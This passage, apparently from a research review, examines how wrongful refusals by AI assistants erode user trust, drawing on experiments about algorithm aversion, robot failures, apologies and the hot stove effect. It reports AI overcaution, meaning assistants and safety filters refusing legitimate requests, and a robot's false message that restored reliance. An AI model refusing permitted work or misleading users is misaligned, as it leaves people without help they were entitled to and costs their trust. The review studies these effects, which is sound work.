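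The experiment had no group that saw ten successes, so it can compare one failure with three but can't show the effect of the first failure.

### What carries over to refusals

These experiments support the first two steps from a refusal to lasting disuse, at least for errors. Seeing a system fail can lower people's confidence in it and make them use it less, even when it is the best option they have. The effects range from a 40-point drop in the share of people choosing a model to a drop of a few cents in a bid. Most of the studies exposed people to several failures. Prahl and Van Swol's experiment comes closest to a single failure after a run of good service, which is usually what people experience when an assistant refuses an urgent request.

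None of these studies shows that people keep avoiding an algorithm after it makes a mistake, because none invited participants back a day or a month later. The laboratory studies by Dietvorst and colleagues and the bicycle experiment each took about 20 minutes. Berger and colleagues measured reliance in the round straight after practice, and Anthis and colleagues took bids in the same session as the failures. In the 2015 studies, participants made one choice that covered every paid prediction, so they couldn't change their minds even during the session. Someone using an AI assistant can choose again with each new task, and may have forgotten an annoyance within a few days.

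A missed forecast is evidence about how accurate the next one will be, whereas a refusal is mainly evidence about whether the assistant will help with similar requests. Suppose a nurse gets 300 useful answers from an assistant, which then refuses the nurse's first question about a dangerous drug dose. The assistant's overall record is still excellent, but it has refused the only overdose question the nurse has asked. Most of these experiments gave each person only one kind of task, so they can't show whether the nurse would also avoid asking the assistant about other subjects.

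Participants in the forecasting studies could always fall back freely on their own judgement, but not everyone whose assistant refuses can do so. People can also adjust a disappointing forecast, which the studies of adjustment suggest matters, whereas a flat refusal gives them nothing to adjust. Partial compliance, in which an assistant gives safe general information but withholds details that could cause harm, gives the user something to build on. It might therefore reduce reliance less than a flat refusal, though none of these experiments tested that.

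Berger and colleagues' result gives some reason to hope that people will respond when a system improves. However, their participants saw the software's estimates in every round, whereas people who have stopped sending an assistant the kind of request it refused may never notice a fix.

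## Experiments on failures at first use and later

A failure may matter more on someone's first day with a system than after a year of good service. Experimenters test this by showing each group the same successes and failures in a different order. Because overall accuracy is the same, any difference in trust between groups must come from the timing or from chance.

### Why the choice of measure matters

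The result of such an experiment depends heavily on when participants report their trust. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 100, and a person revises it after every trial by moving a fifth of the way towards the latest result, which counts as 100 for a success and 0 for a failure:

new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (result − old trust)

This person gives no special weight to first impressions. If one of 14 trials fails, they lose the following amounts of trust compared with someone who sees only successes.

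| Measure | Failure in the first trial | Failure in the last trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the last trial | 1 point | 20 points |
| Average of ratings after every trial | 7 points | 1 point |

Researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether early or late failures do more harm, even with the same people, depending on how they use ratings. A single rating at the end of a session makes a late failure look much worse because no successes have followed it, while averaging ratings from the whole session makes an early failure look worse because that failure lowers many later ratings.

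The clearest evidence that late failures do more damage comes from a single rating at the end of an experiment. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people review an AI's verdicts on 14 images. Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. The AI made one mistake, on the first image, the last image or one in between, except in a control group, which saw no mistakes. In every mistake, the AI flagged something harmless as dangerous, as a safety filter does when it causes a wrongful refusal.

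Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale. The average was 3.11 after a mistake in the first image and 3.01 after one in the last. Severity mattered more when the mistake came last, with averages of 2.72 after a serious mistake and 3.35 after a minor one. The differences were statistically significant only in the military scenario. Some social media moderators who saw a serious mistake in the first image changed their minds as correct verdicts followed. One wrote that the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Those who saw the mistake last saw no further verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether their trust would have recovered too.

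In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) tracked participants' trust while they worked with a robot whose reliability dropped at different times. Early drops reduced trust in ways that ratings taken after the run did not show. Trust also had inertia, lagging behind changes in the robot's performance.

In an earlier experiment, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people steered a real robot through a slalom course and could choose to let it drive itself. Drops in reliability affected their trust, as well as how often and when they switched between steering it themselves and letting it drive. However, their trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance, so even a rating taken during the task is an imperfect guide to how people judge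 a machine.

*A matter of consequences* also found that a robot's errors did more damage when they came at the beginning and had severe consequences. The evidence comes from 154 people who followed an interactive story and six who met repeatedly with a physical robot over three weeks. The finding matches that of Freel and colleagues on severity but not on timing. The study with the physical robot was unusually long for this kind of research, but six people are too few to settle the matter.

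### Whether a bad start leaves a lasting impression

An experiment can show that first impressions have a special influence only if people still judge a system differently after they have all seen the same record. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, come close to this. They analysed data from 111 people who had reviewed an AI's labels for 40 photographs of insects and similar animals. About half had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the rest knew little or nothing about the subject. The AI labelled 19 photographs correctly and 21 incorrectly. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, while others saw all the incorrect ones first.

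Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. Trained participants trusted the system significantly less on average when the errors came first. The order made no significant difference for novices, who trusted the system too much either way.

The averages alone don't show a first-impression effect, because anyone who simply tracked the record would report more trust after a good start. The share of correct labels seen so far averaged 80% in one order and 17% in the other across the eight points when participants gave ratings.

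Participants' final accuracy estimates are more convincing, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Among trained participants, those who saw the correct labels first gave higher estimates than those who started with errors, even though the latter had just seen 19 correct labels in a row. The opposite would be expected if recent experience dominated. One trained participant noticed that the system had improved but still distrusted it because its earlier mistakes "were too scandalous". Of the 27 trained people who started with errors, 11 described strong distrust and eight said their trust had increased.

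The effect of order was weaker on a general trust questionnaire at the end, and not statistically significant. The participants also saw 21 errors in a row, which is very different from a single refusal, and they had to review every photograph whether or not they trusted the system. Since the system was wrong more than half the time, the experts' distrust was reasonable.

Novices probably reacted less because they couldn't spot the errors, as Nourani and colleagues acknowledge. When an assistant refuses, anyone can see that it has declined to help, but it may take expertise to see that it should have helped. A security analyst knows that a question about a piece of malware is routine, while a beginner may assume that the assistant had a good reason to decline.

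People may also judge reliability before they have enough evidence to be confident, as *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found in an experiment with robots. If they then pay less attention to later evidence, the first few results will influence their judgment too much.

Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, varied how well a robot guided people in the first round of a navigation task and found a significant loss of trust after a single failure. In related simulations with more than 1,000 participants, most people initially followed an emergency guidance robot, but after it made one mistake, most would not follow it in a later emergency. These are among the few findings about a single failure with high (if simulated) stakes. Participants had only just met the robot, so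 the findings don't show whether a long record of good guidance would have preserved their trust after a failure.

### Recovery after a bad start

Most of these experiments took place in one sitting, but *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions over several days. In each session, participants searched twice for a house that met a list of requirements and earned a £0.25 bonus for each correct choice. They could look through 12 houses themselves or click a button for the system's suggestion. The system gave either good or bad advice throughout a session, and the eight groups covered every possible sequence of good and bad sessions. Participants completed a 12-item trust questionnaire after each session.

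When only one of the three sessions was good, trust averaged over all three was significantly higher if the good session came first than if it came last. When two sessions were good, the order made no significant difference. People who had a bad session followed by two good ones gained trust after each good session, which Tolmeijer and colleagues had not expected. As in the insect study, averaging favours a good start because trust gained in the first session can carry over into the ratings for the next two.

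The records of who clicked the button are more useful here, because participants could ignore the system. The following are the shares of participants who asked for a suggestion, with the groups pooled by the quality of their first session.

| Advice in the first session | First search | Second search | First search two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (100 people) | 66% | 50% | 59% |
| Good (101 people) | 71% | 64% | 73% |

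The groups already differed by five points on the first search, before anyone had seen advice. The gap grew to 14 points on both later searches. Bad advice at the start therefore seems to have discouraged perhaps one person in ten from asking for help, though with groups of this size, chance could account for much of that. More than half of those who had received bad advice still asked for help two days later.

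The gap also closed when the advice improved. By the last search of the third session, 69% of the people who had one bad session followed by two good ones asked for a suggestion, the same share as among those who had received only good advice. This is the best evidence so far that use can recover after a bad start. But participants were paid to come back and had the button in front of them each time, unlike someone who has given up on an assistant outside a study.

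In a betting game, trust was slower to recover. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues showed people 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result.

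For a control group of 39 people, the AI was right about 70% of the time and its stated confidence was a useful guide throughout. Another 30 people saw ten answers like these, then five wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more with useful confidence levels. After the five errors, this second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with about 7 cents in the control group. In the last 20 trials, the second group still bet 22% less on average (5.3 cents compared with 6.8).

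By then, the people who had seen the errors were nearly as good as the control group at telling whether the AI was right (90% compared with 92%), but they were less willing to bet on their judgement. So they won less from the nineteenth trial onwards, averaging 158 cents compared with 207 cents for the control group. However, people could also bet that the AI was wrong, so the bets measured confidence in their own judgement of the AI rather than trust in it.

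Bets fell less after fewer errors, averaging 6.4 cents in the last 20 trials after one confident error and 5.9 cents after three. The drop after a single error was small enough to be due to chance, though that group had only 27 people. The 60 trials took less than seven minutes on average, so the 45 trials without recovery lasted about five minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might weaken distrust. The errors always began at the eleventh trial, so the experiment shows that a loss of trust can persist, but not that an early loss persists longer than a late one.

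### First experiences with language models

In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Rejc (2026) studied 18 people who carried out tasks with augmented-reality displays and instructions from a language model. Some of the early instructions were wrong. Trust fell after these errors, then stabilized at a significantly lower level than among people who had received accurate instructions in a companion study. People who trusted the model more followed more of its bad advice and performed worse, so some loss of trust was useful. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the study had 18 participants and the comparison group came from a separate study. Because that group received accurate instructions, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the same errors would have reduced trust less if they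 had come later.

A field study better shows what people do when they are free to stop using an AI assistant. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues analysed 315 conversations between 182 university students and ChatGPT during science, mathematics and economics quizzes in autumn 2023. Students had about three quiz questions each and could consult ChatGPT on any of them. Nearly half (87 students) consulted it only once. The researchers suggest that a bad first experience may have discouraged some of them, while others may have preferred their usual human tutors or already known enough not to need help.

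Their data only slightly support the first explanation. Of the 87 students who stopped, 33 (38%) had received a wrong or irrelevant reply, compared with 31% of conversations among students who used ChatGPT more than once. The other 54 had received a correct and relevant reply, so a failure by ChatGPT can't explain why they stopped.

Some of the irrelevant replies were refusals based on a lack of ability or information. When one student asked for a graph, for instance, ChatGPT replied that it could not create or display one. The published counts don't separate these refusals from other irrelevant replies, so they can't show whether refusals drove more students away than the others did.

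The researchers also report that poor patterns of reliance often persisted from one question to the next. A student might ignore correct advice on one question, then misapply it on another, and get both wrong. But the two such patterns they highlight cover only eight students, and another eight went from a right answer to a wrong one. These students were new to ChatGPT and had only 30 minutes with it, so many may not have learned to use it yet.

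### New and long-standing users

A refusal might damage a new user's trust more because they have little good experience to weigh against it. An assistant that refuses after helping twice has failed a third of the time, but one refusal after 200 successes barely changes its record. But a long-standing user has come to expect help, so a refusal may surprise them more.

The evidence on lasting effects moderately favours the first prediction. Trained participants in the insect study held on to a bad first impression even after a long run of correct labels, and in the housing study a single good session helped most when it came first. Research on trust between people also supports this prediction. According to *No second chance to make trusting first impression, or is there?* (2021), a press release on work at the University of New Hampshire, trust established early in a relationship still has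 benefits after a later violation.

The evidence that surprising failures do more damage is weaker. Prahl and Van Swol's participants quickly discounted a computer's advice when it turned bad after a good run, but no group in that experiment received the bad advice first. Anthis and colleagues found that failures on easy tasks, which ought to be more surprising, reduced bids hardly more than failures on hard ones. Freel and colleagues did find the lowest trust after a serious mistake at the end, so a refusal in an emergency could sharply reduce a long-standing user's trust at the time. That trust may recover if the person keeps using the assistant, as it did for some of the people who saw a mistake early, but someone who leaves because of the refusal will have no later experience of the assistant to restore it.

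Long experience with an assistant may also protect against a loss of trust less than it seems to, because people judge a system partly by the type of task. In another version of the betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed mathematics and trivia questions and put confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may therefore react to a failure partly like a new user when first asking for a different kind of help.

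## Experiments on apologies and other ways to regain trust

Some people who saw a system fail early came to trust it again once it worked well. A provider whose assistant wrongly refused a request will want to speed up this recovery, or win back a user who doesn't want to try again. Trust repair is the attempt to do either after a trust violation, which occurs when a trusted party falls short of others' expectations.

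The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof can we trust them again* describes an experiment in which 164 people worked with a robot that loaded boxes and sometimes picked the wrong one. After a mistake, the robot apologized ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box"), denied it (saying it had picked the right box, so something else must have gone wrong), explained it ("I see that was the wrong serial number") or promised to do better. These are the usual ways to repair trust with words. Repairing trust through performance would mean picking the right boxes from then on, which none of these statements guarantees. Success can mean that people say they trust the system again or that they go back to using it, and either may happen without the other.

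### Failures of competence and of integrity

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested whether the best response to a breach of trust depends on the kind of breach people think has occurred. A competence violation casts doubt on someone's skills, and an integrity violation casts doubt on their principles.

In the first experiment, 200 business students played managers who were hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter mentioned that the applicant had been accused at her last job of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. The applicant either took responsibility, apologized and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

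The students then rated how likely they were to hire her, from 1 to 7. A separate pilot group of 71 students had given ratings just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her response.

| Accusation | Before it (pilot) | After it (pilot) | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | 5.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| She did it on purpose | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

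An apology worked somewhat better than a denial after an accusation of ignorance, but a denial worked better after an accusation of dishonesty. Both responses reversed much of the drop in ratings, but neither reversed all of it.

Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how people interpret single events. People see one success as good evidence of skill, because an incompetent person could not have managed it, while one failure may be a bad day. They see one honest act as weak evidence of honesty, because dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them, but they assume that only a dishonest person would cheat even once. An apology admits the act and promises improvement. The admission does little damage when the fault was a lack of skill, but a lot when it was a lack of honesty.

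The apology for ignorance did not make the applicant seem more competent, with an average competence rating of 4.6 after an apology and 4.5 after a denial. But her perceived integrity was higher after an apology, at 5.3 compared with 4.3. If reliance on AI depends mainly on perceived competence, as the results of *Personalized to Persuade* suggest, an apology for a wrongful refusal could improve users' opinion of the provider without making them use its assistant more.

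In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. When the ruling found her guilty, they were much more willing to hire her if she had apologized than if she had denied the accusation, whether it was of ignorance (4.2 compared with 2.9) or dishonesty (4.1 compared with 2.8). This matters for refusals because the user has seen the refusal, so the provider can't credibly deny that it happened. At most, the provider can insist that the refusal was correct, and a user with a legitimate request has good reason to think it wasn't.

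Providers can also say nothing. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) ran two experiments on people who neither confirmed nor denied an accusation, and concluded that this was a poor response to both kinds of violation. It doesn't dispel the suspicion of guilt, as a denial can, or signal that the person will do better, as an apology can. If an assistant refuses without giving a reason and the provider then stays silent, the user is left with much the same doubts.

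### "It can't help" or "it won't help me"

Users can see a wrongful refusal as a failure of competence, if they blame a crude filter, or of integrity, if they think the assistant understood the request and chose not to help. The usual wording encourages the second interpretation, since most of the refusals Li and colleagues coded appealed to ethics.

The best way to regain trust depends on which of the two readings users adopt. If users think the assistant couldn't recognize a legitimate request, the provider should admit the mistake, apologize and show that the assistant now gets it right. One good answer to the question it refused should do a lot to restore trust, because people take a success as proof of ability. If users think the assistant was unwilling to help them, an apology confirms that someone chose to refuse them, and one good answer proves little because the assistant may refuse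 the next request. A published change to the rules, or a commitment in advance like the one OpenAI offers approved security teams, should be more effective. These predictions come from research on job applicants and still need testing on refusals.

Apologies may fail to restore trust in machines. People can blame a person's mistake on tiredness or lack of effort, but those explanations don't apply to software, which will presumably do the same thing next time. A single failure may therefore lower people's opinion of an AI assistant's competence more than of an accountant's.

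In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the accusation always concerned the same tax return, and only the description of the motive changed. Providers can also choose how to describe a wrongful refusal, and will be tempted to call every one a technical error. Some are, as when a filter stopped ChatGPT from writing the name David Mayer. But if a filter is designed to block all working attack code, it is false to call one of those blocks a glitch, and a customer who finds out will know they were misled as well as wrongly refused.

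### Recovery after selfishness and after lies

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) measured how much more damage a lie does than bad behaviour alone. In the experiment, 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game for money. In each round, a player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to give back. At the end, the experimenters paid each player for one round drawn at random.

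The partner, which was not real, returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Before the first two rounds, half the players also received notes in which the partner falsely said it would return $12. Before the third round, players received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time from then on, both, or neither.

Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the players' choices. The table shows the model's estimates of how much each kind of message changed the share of players who passed the money, in percentage points, compared with players who received no messages.

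| Messages received | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Projected long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology only | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Earlier lies only | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

Players who received a promise trusted their partner again at once. Those who didn't caught up within a few rounds because they saw the partner behave well, so the promise sped up a recovery that good behaviour would have produced on its own. The apology made no significant difference. It expressed regret but included no promise or explanation, whereas the accountant's apology in Kim and colleagues' experiments came with an assurance that the mistake would not happen again. Some of that apology's effect may have come from the assurance.

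Players who had received false notes were slower to pass money than those who had not, even as the partner kept returning $9, and the gap was still growing slightly in round 6. A promise also lost most of its effect after a lie, raising the share of players who passed in round 3 by only about 7 percentage points. The claim that trust never fully recovers from deception is projected from four rounds of good behaviour, and a longer game might show a slow recovery.

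An open refusal resembles the selfish rounds without the false notes, since the user loses out but nobody has misled them. On this evidence, good service alone could restore use fairly quickly. A restriction that makes answers worse without telling the user is closer to a lie, and so is a message that cites a lack of ability when the real reason is a rule. A provider that announces a fix is also making a promise, and if the assistant refuses the same request again, users will probably trust the provider's next announcement less.

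Even in rounds when players kept their money, they learned what the partner would have returned, which made trust easier to regain than it would be in ordinary life. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that people who break off a relationship after a bad experience will find it harder to see later good behaviour.

### Robots that guide people out of a building

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) used a simulated fire, which is closer to needing help urgently than losing a few dollars to a stranger is. Participants moved through a virtual office on their own computers and first followed a robot to a meeting room. The robot went straight there for one group and took a detour through and around another room for everyone else.

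A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. According to the instructions, they would not survive otherwise. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a standard exit sign pointed to another about equally far away. Of the 56 people whom the robot had guided efficiently, 71% followed it again. Of the 58 who had followed it on the detour and received no message, 24% did.

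Other groups also went on the detour but saw a message in a speech bubble above the robot. On arrival at the meeting room, some saw either an apology for taking so long or "I promise to be a better guide next time." Others saw nearly the same messages during the emergency, with "this time" replacing "next time" in the promise. The late messages raised the share who followed the robot to roughly the level seen with the efficient robot. The early ones made no significant difference compared with no message, but those groups had only 25 and 34 people, so a modest benefit is possible. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, give the combined figures as 40% for early messages and 79% for late ones.

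The effect of timing is surprising because only a short question and a paragraph about the fire separated the two moments. Robinette and colleagues suggest that "next time" may never come, while a promise about "this time" concerns a decision the person is making now.

Nayyar and Wagner repeated the comparison and got a similar result: 23% of participants followed after an early message and 70% after a late one. When the late message disappeared after three seconds, 53% followed. In a version without an emergency, 42% followed after an early message and 50% after a late one, a difference that could be due to chance. Timing therefore seems to matter most when people are under pressure.

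Both experiments may exaggerate the benefit of a late message. The researchers excluded participants who could not say afterwards what the robot's message was. These participants made up 29% of the valid responses in the first experiment and about 45% in the second. Someone who turned away from the robot as soon as the alarm sounded had less chance to read a late message. Excluding such people would remove many who didn't follow the robot and so raise the percentage of remaining participants who did.

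If the finding holds for assistants, an apology printed under the refusal comes too early. A notice that the filter now accepts malware logs would help more if it appeared when a security analyst was about to upload one. However, the provider can show the notice only to people who still open the assistant, and would need another channel to reach everyone else.

A message can also restore reliance on a robot without giving people a sound reason for it. Another group saw the message "This exit is closer" during the emergency, and significantly more of them followed the robot than after the detour alone. The message was false, because the two exits were about equally far away.

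Of the 149 participants who didn't follow the robot, 126 took the nearby marked exit and only five failed to get out in time. Most lost nothing by ignoring the robot, so their behaviour was not disuse in the narrow sense.

### Too much trust in a real building

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a later experiment by the same research group, which took place in a real building and had a very different result. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, in some cases taking it into the wrong room and twice round in a circle first. For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing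 towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 people in the main part of the experiment followed the robot during the emergency, though half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. It hadn't apologized or promised anything. In later trials, people began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

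The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had already failed. They suspect the volunteers saw the robot as an authority figure in a moment of stress. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) acknowledge that some of their experiments conflict with their theory of trust.

Urgency can evidently make people rely on a system that has just let them down, so a failure at a critical moment need not drive them away. Someone whose assistant refused to help in one emergency might turn to it first in the next because it is there. But the comparison is loose, because the robot always offered directions, good or bad, while a refusal gives the user nothing to follow. The volunteers also had only a few seconds to decide in a smoky corridor, whereas a person at a computer can open a rival assistant in another tab.

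The result is also a reason not to judge attempts to regain trust by how many people start relying on the system again. People should trust a robot that leads them into a blocked room less than they trusted this one. Regaining trust is useful only if the system has become good enough to justify people's renewed reliance on it.

### Explanations for people with low trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to correct both too little and too much reliance. They changed what an assistant showed people at the next decision, rather than asking them to forgive an earlier mistake. Some participants were doctors, who each diagnosed 30 artificial patients. For each patient, the doctor chose one of four diagnoses, saw the assistant's choice and its stated confidence, and could then switch. The doctor then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from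 0 to 10.

The simulated assistant was right 71% of the time, while the doctors on their own were right 74% of the time. When the assistant was right and a doctor had first chosen a different diagnosis, doctors with low trust rejected the assistant's diagnosis in 68% of cases, compared with 40% when trust was higher. When the assistant was wrong, doctors with high trust switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% when trust was lower. The researchers did not assign trust levels at random, so part of the difference may reflect what kind of doctor comes to distrust an assistant.

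In the next experiment, some participants also saw a short argument for the assistant's answer whenever their trust was at 4 or below. The researchers tested this on doctors and on lay people answering school science questions. When trust was low, the explanations reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. The language model that wrote the explanations was instructed to argue for the assistant's answer, right or wrong, but participants with low trust apparently read them critically enough to benefit anyway.

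Giving the doctors an explanation at every decision was less useful and made them less accurate overall. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people constantly saw misleading arguments and learned to discount them. When trust was high, they instead gave reasons why the assistant might be wrong, which made people less likely to accept bad advice.

When trust was low, some people answering science questions saw "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer appeared, although the AI did no extra processing. This message, which gave no new information, did not reduce mistaken rejections much or improve decisions.

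The explanations also worked with a real language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. At moments of low trust, people answering science questions rejected 44% of its correct suggestions when it gave explanations, compared with 65% when it didn't. Each group had only 30 people.

A company would find this hard to copy because its users don't rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session, but their best method's estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings. Refusals are easier to identify because the provider's logs show who received one and what they had asked. The provider could give those users more support the next time they bring a similar task. But the assistant would have to give an answer that time, because explaining why it won't help is different from arguing that its diagnosis is right.

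### Stated trust and renewed use

Within a single session, what people said about trust usually matched what they did. Of the 262 players in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, only 24 ever reported more trust in a round when they kept the money than in one when they passed it. In the simulated fire, 66% of the people whom the robot had guided efficiently said they trusted it, and 71% followed it. Among those who had been led on a detour and received no message, 21% said they trusted it and 24% followed it.

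Ratings given after the game matched players' behavior less closely. Among players who had not been lied to, those who had received a promise rated their partner 4.8 out of 7 for trust, integrity, honesty and reliability, while those who had received no message gave a rating of 3.5. Yet by round 6 the two groups passed money about equally often. Similarly, a company that sends a well-worded promise after a bad refusal could get better survey scores for months but no more use than if it had fixed the problem without a message.

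*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) examines a choice closer to returning or staying away. Before each of two mazes, participants decided whether they wanted a robot's guidance. Stated trust fell by 53% when the robot performed poorly, and it correlated strongly with the decision to use the robot (0.745, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Participants did not know that the robot would perform the same way in both mazes, but those who turned down a bad guide were right to do so.

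## Why people who stop using a system do not learn that it was fixed

An apology or a run of good service can restore trust only among people who still use the system enough to notice it. A user who stops bringing an assistant a certain kind of request gets no new evidence about how it would respond, so a bad impression can outlast the fault that caused it. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name refers to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one.

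### How the effect arises

Users are more likely to correct an underestimate of how often an assistant wrongly refuses than an overestimate. Suppose an assistant wrongly refuses 10% of requests. A user who believes the figure is 2% keeps asking, runs into refusals and raises the estimate, but a user who believes it is 30% may go elsewhere and see no more responses that could correct it. Even if both errors are equally common at first, most of those that remain after a few months will be overestimates.

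Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, applied the same reasoning to impressions of other people. Bad first impressions are more stable than good ones because people avoid those they dislike. Bad impressions are more likely to change when people meet often regardless of whether they like each other, which may be one reason people judge those around them more favourably than outsiders.

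*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the effect also occurs when people use something less without stopping altogether. In one example, a learner tries an option whose results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results average more than zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The learner then averages all the results.

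Someone whose first two results average +1 ends up with an estimate of about +0.17, because ten further results dilute the lucky start. Someone who starts at −1 ends up at about −0.67. Across all learners, the average estimate is −0.14 instead of zero, and 59% underestimate the option. The general formula for the average error in this example is:

average error = −σ√k (h − l) ÷ [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

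Here k is the number of first tries, h is the number of further tries after a good start, l is the number after a bad start, and σ is the standard deviation of the results. The error grows in proportion to σ, so people will underestimate an erratic service more than a steady one of the same average quality.

Nobody in this example reasons badly, but a careful learner might give less weight to a small sample. Denrell therefore repeated the exercise with learners who knew how good such options generally are and updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their beliefs were right on average, but 53% of them thought their option was worse than average, when only half of the options were. With noisier results, the share rose to 58%. The average was still right because the pessimists had less evidence, so their views were less extreme.

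Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, proved that such errors can arise even if people process their information perfectly and know how they got it. It is enough that people choose what to try based on the results they want, as most users of an assistant do. Someone who still avoids an assistant a year after it was fixed may therefore be missing out despite reasoning correctly.

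### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A user has made ten requests to an assistant, which refused one of them, so the user expects it to refuse 10% of the time. Help with an urgent request is worth 1, a refusal costs 5 because it wastes time the user doesn't have, and the best alternative is worth 0.3. If p is the expected refusal rate, the value of taking an urgent request to the assistant is:

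value = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 5 = 1 − 6p

The assistant is worth using while this is at least 0.3, which means while p is no higher than 11.7%.

| The user's experience | Expected refusal rate | Value of an urgent request | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal in 10 requests | 10.0% | 0.40 | Assistant |
| One more refusal (2 in 11) | 18.2% | −0.09 | Alternative |
| Then six helpful answers (2 in 17) | 11.8% | 0.29 | Alternative |
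| Then seven helpful answers (2 in 18) | 11.1% | 0.33 | Assistant |

Suppose the provider cuts the true refusal rate to 1% the day after the second refusal. The assistant is now worth 0.94 for an urgent request, so the user loses 0.64 each time they choose the alternative. But the user's estimate of the refusal rate stays at 18.2%, because only new answers could lower it.

The last two rows show what happens if the user keeps asking the assistant routine questions and counts the answers as evidence about urgent ones. Asking routine questions still makes sense because, if a refusal does no harm, the value of asking one is 0.82 at the same expected refusal rate, well above the alternative. After seven helpful answers, which might take a day, the user would trust the assistant with an urgent request again. However, this would happen whether or not the provider had fixed anything. If a filter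 blocks only malware, the user can't tell from answers about spreadsheets whether it has improved.

The user in the example leaves after one refusal because their record with the assistant is short and they lose a lot from a refusal. Someone with 10 refusals in 100 requests would also expect a rate of 10%, but one more refusal would raise it only to 10.9%, so they would stay. If the loss from a refusal were 1 instead of 5, the assistant would be worth using at refusal rates up to 35%, and the original user would stay too.

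### Which users stay away longest

On this account, a refusal should usually lead to lasting disuse only for tasks where another refusal would cause serious problems. People would keep using the assistant for routine tasks, so a provider that looks only at how often they log in could miss the loss completely.

People can trust a system for some functions and not others, which Lee and See call functional specificity. This limits the damage from a refusal but may also make it last longer. If a security analyst treats malware questions as a separate case, good answers on other topics will not persuade the analyst to ask the assistant about malware again.

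Disuse should also last longer when the need is rare. Suppose the user in the example still takes one urgent request in ten to the assistant, perhaps because the alternative is unavailable. Getting seven helpful answers then takes about 70 urgent requests, which is ten weeks for someone who has one a day but 35 years for someone who has two a year. A security team like Hugging Face's, which switched models during a break-in, may go a long time before it has another log of that kind to analyse.

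People with rare needs also have less reason to experiment. The user estimates that an urgent request is worth 0.3 with the alternative and −0.09 with the assistant, so trying the assistant again means an expected loss of 0.39. A user who discovers the fix would gain 0.64 on every later urgent request. That is probably worth the risk for someone who expects hundreds of them, but someone who expects only one more might reasonably stay with the alternative and never learn about the fix.

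### An aid that improved unnoticed

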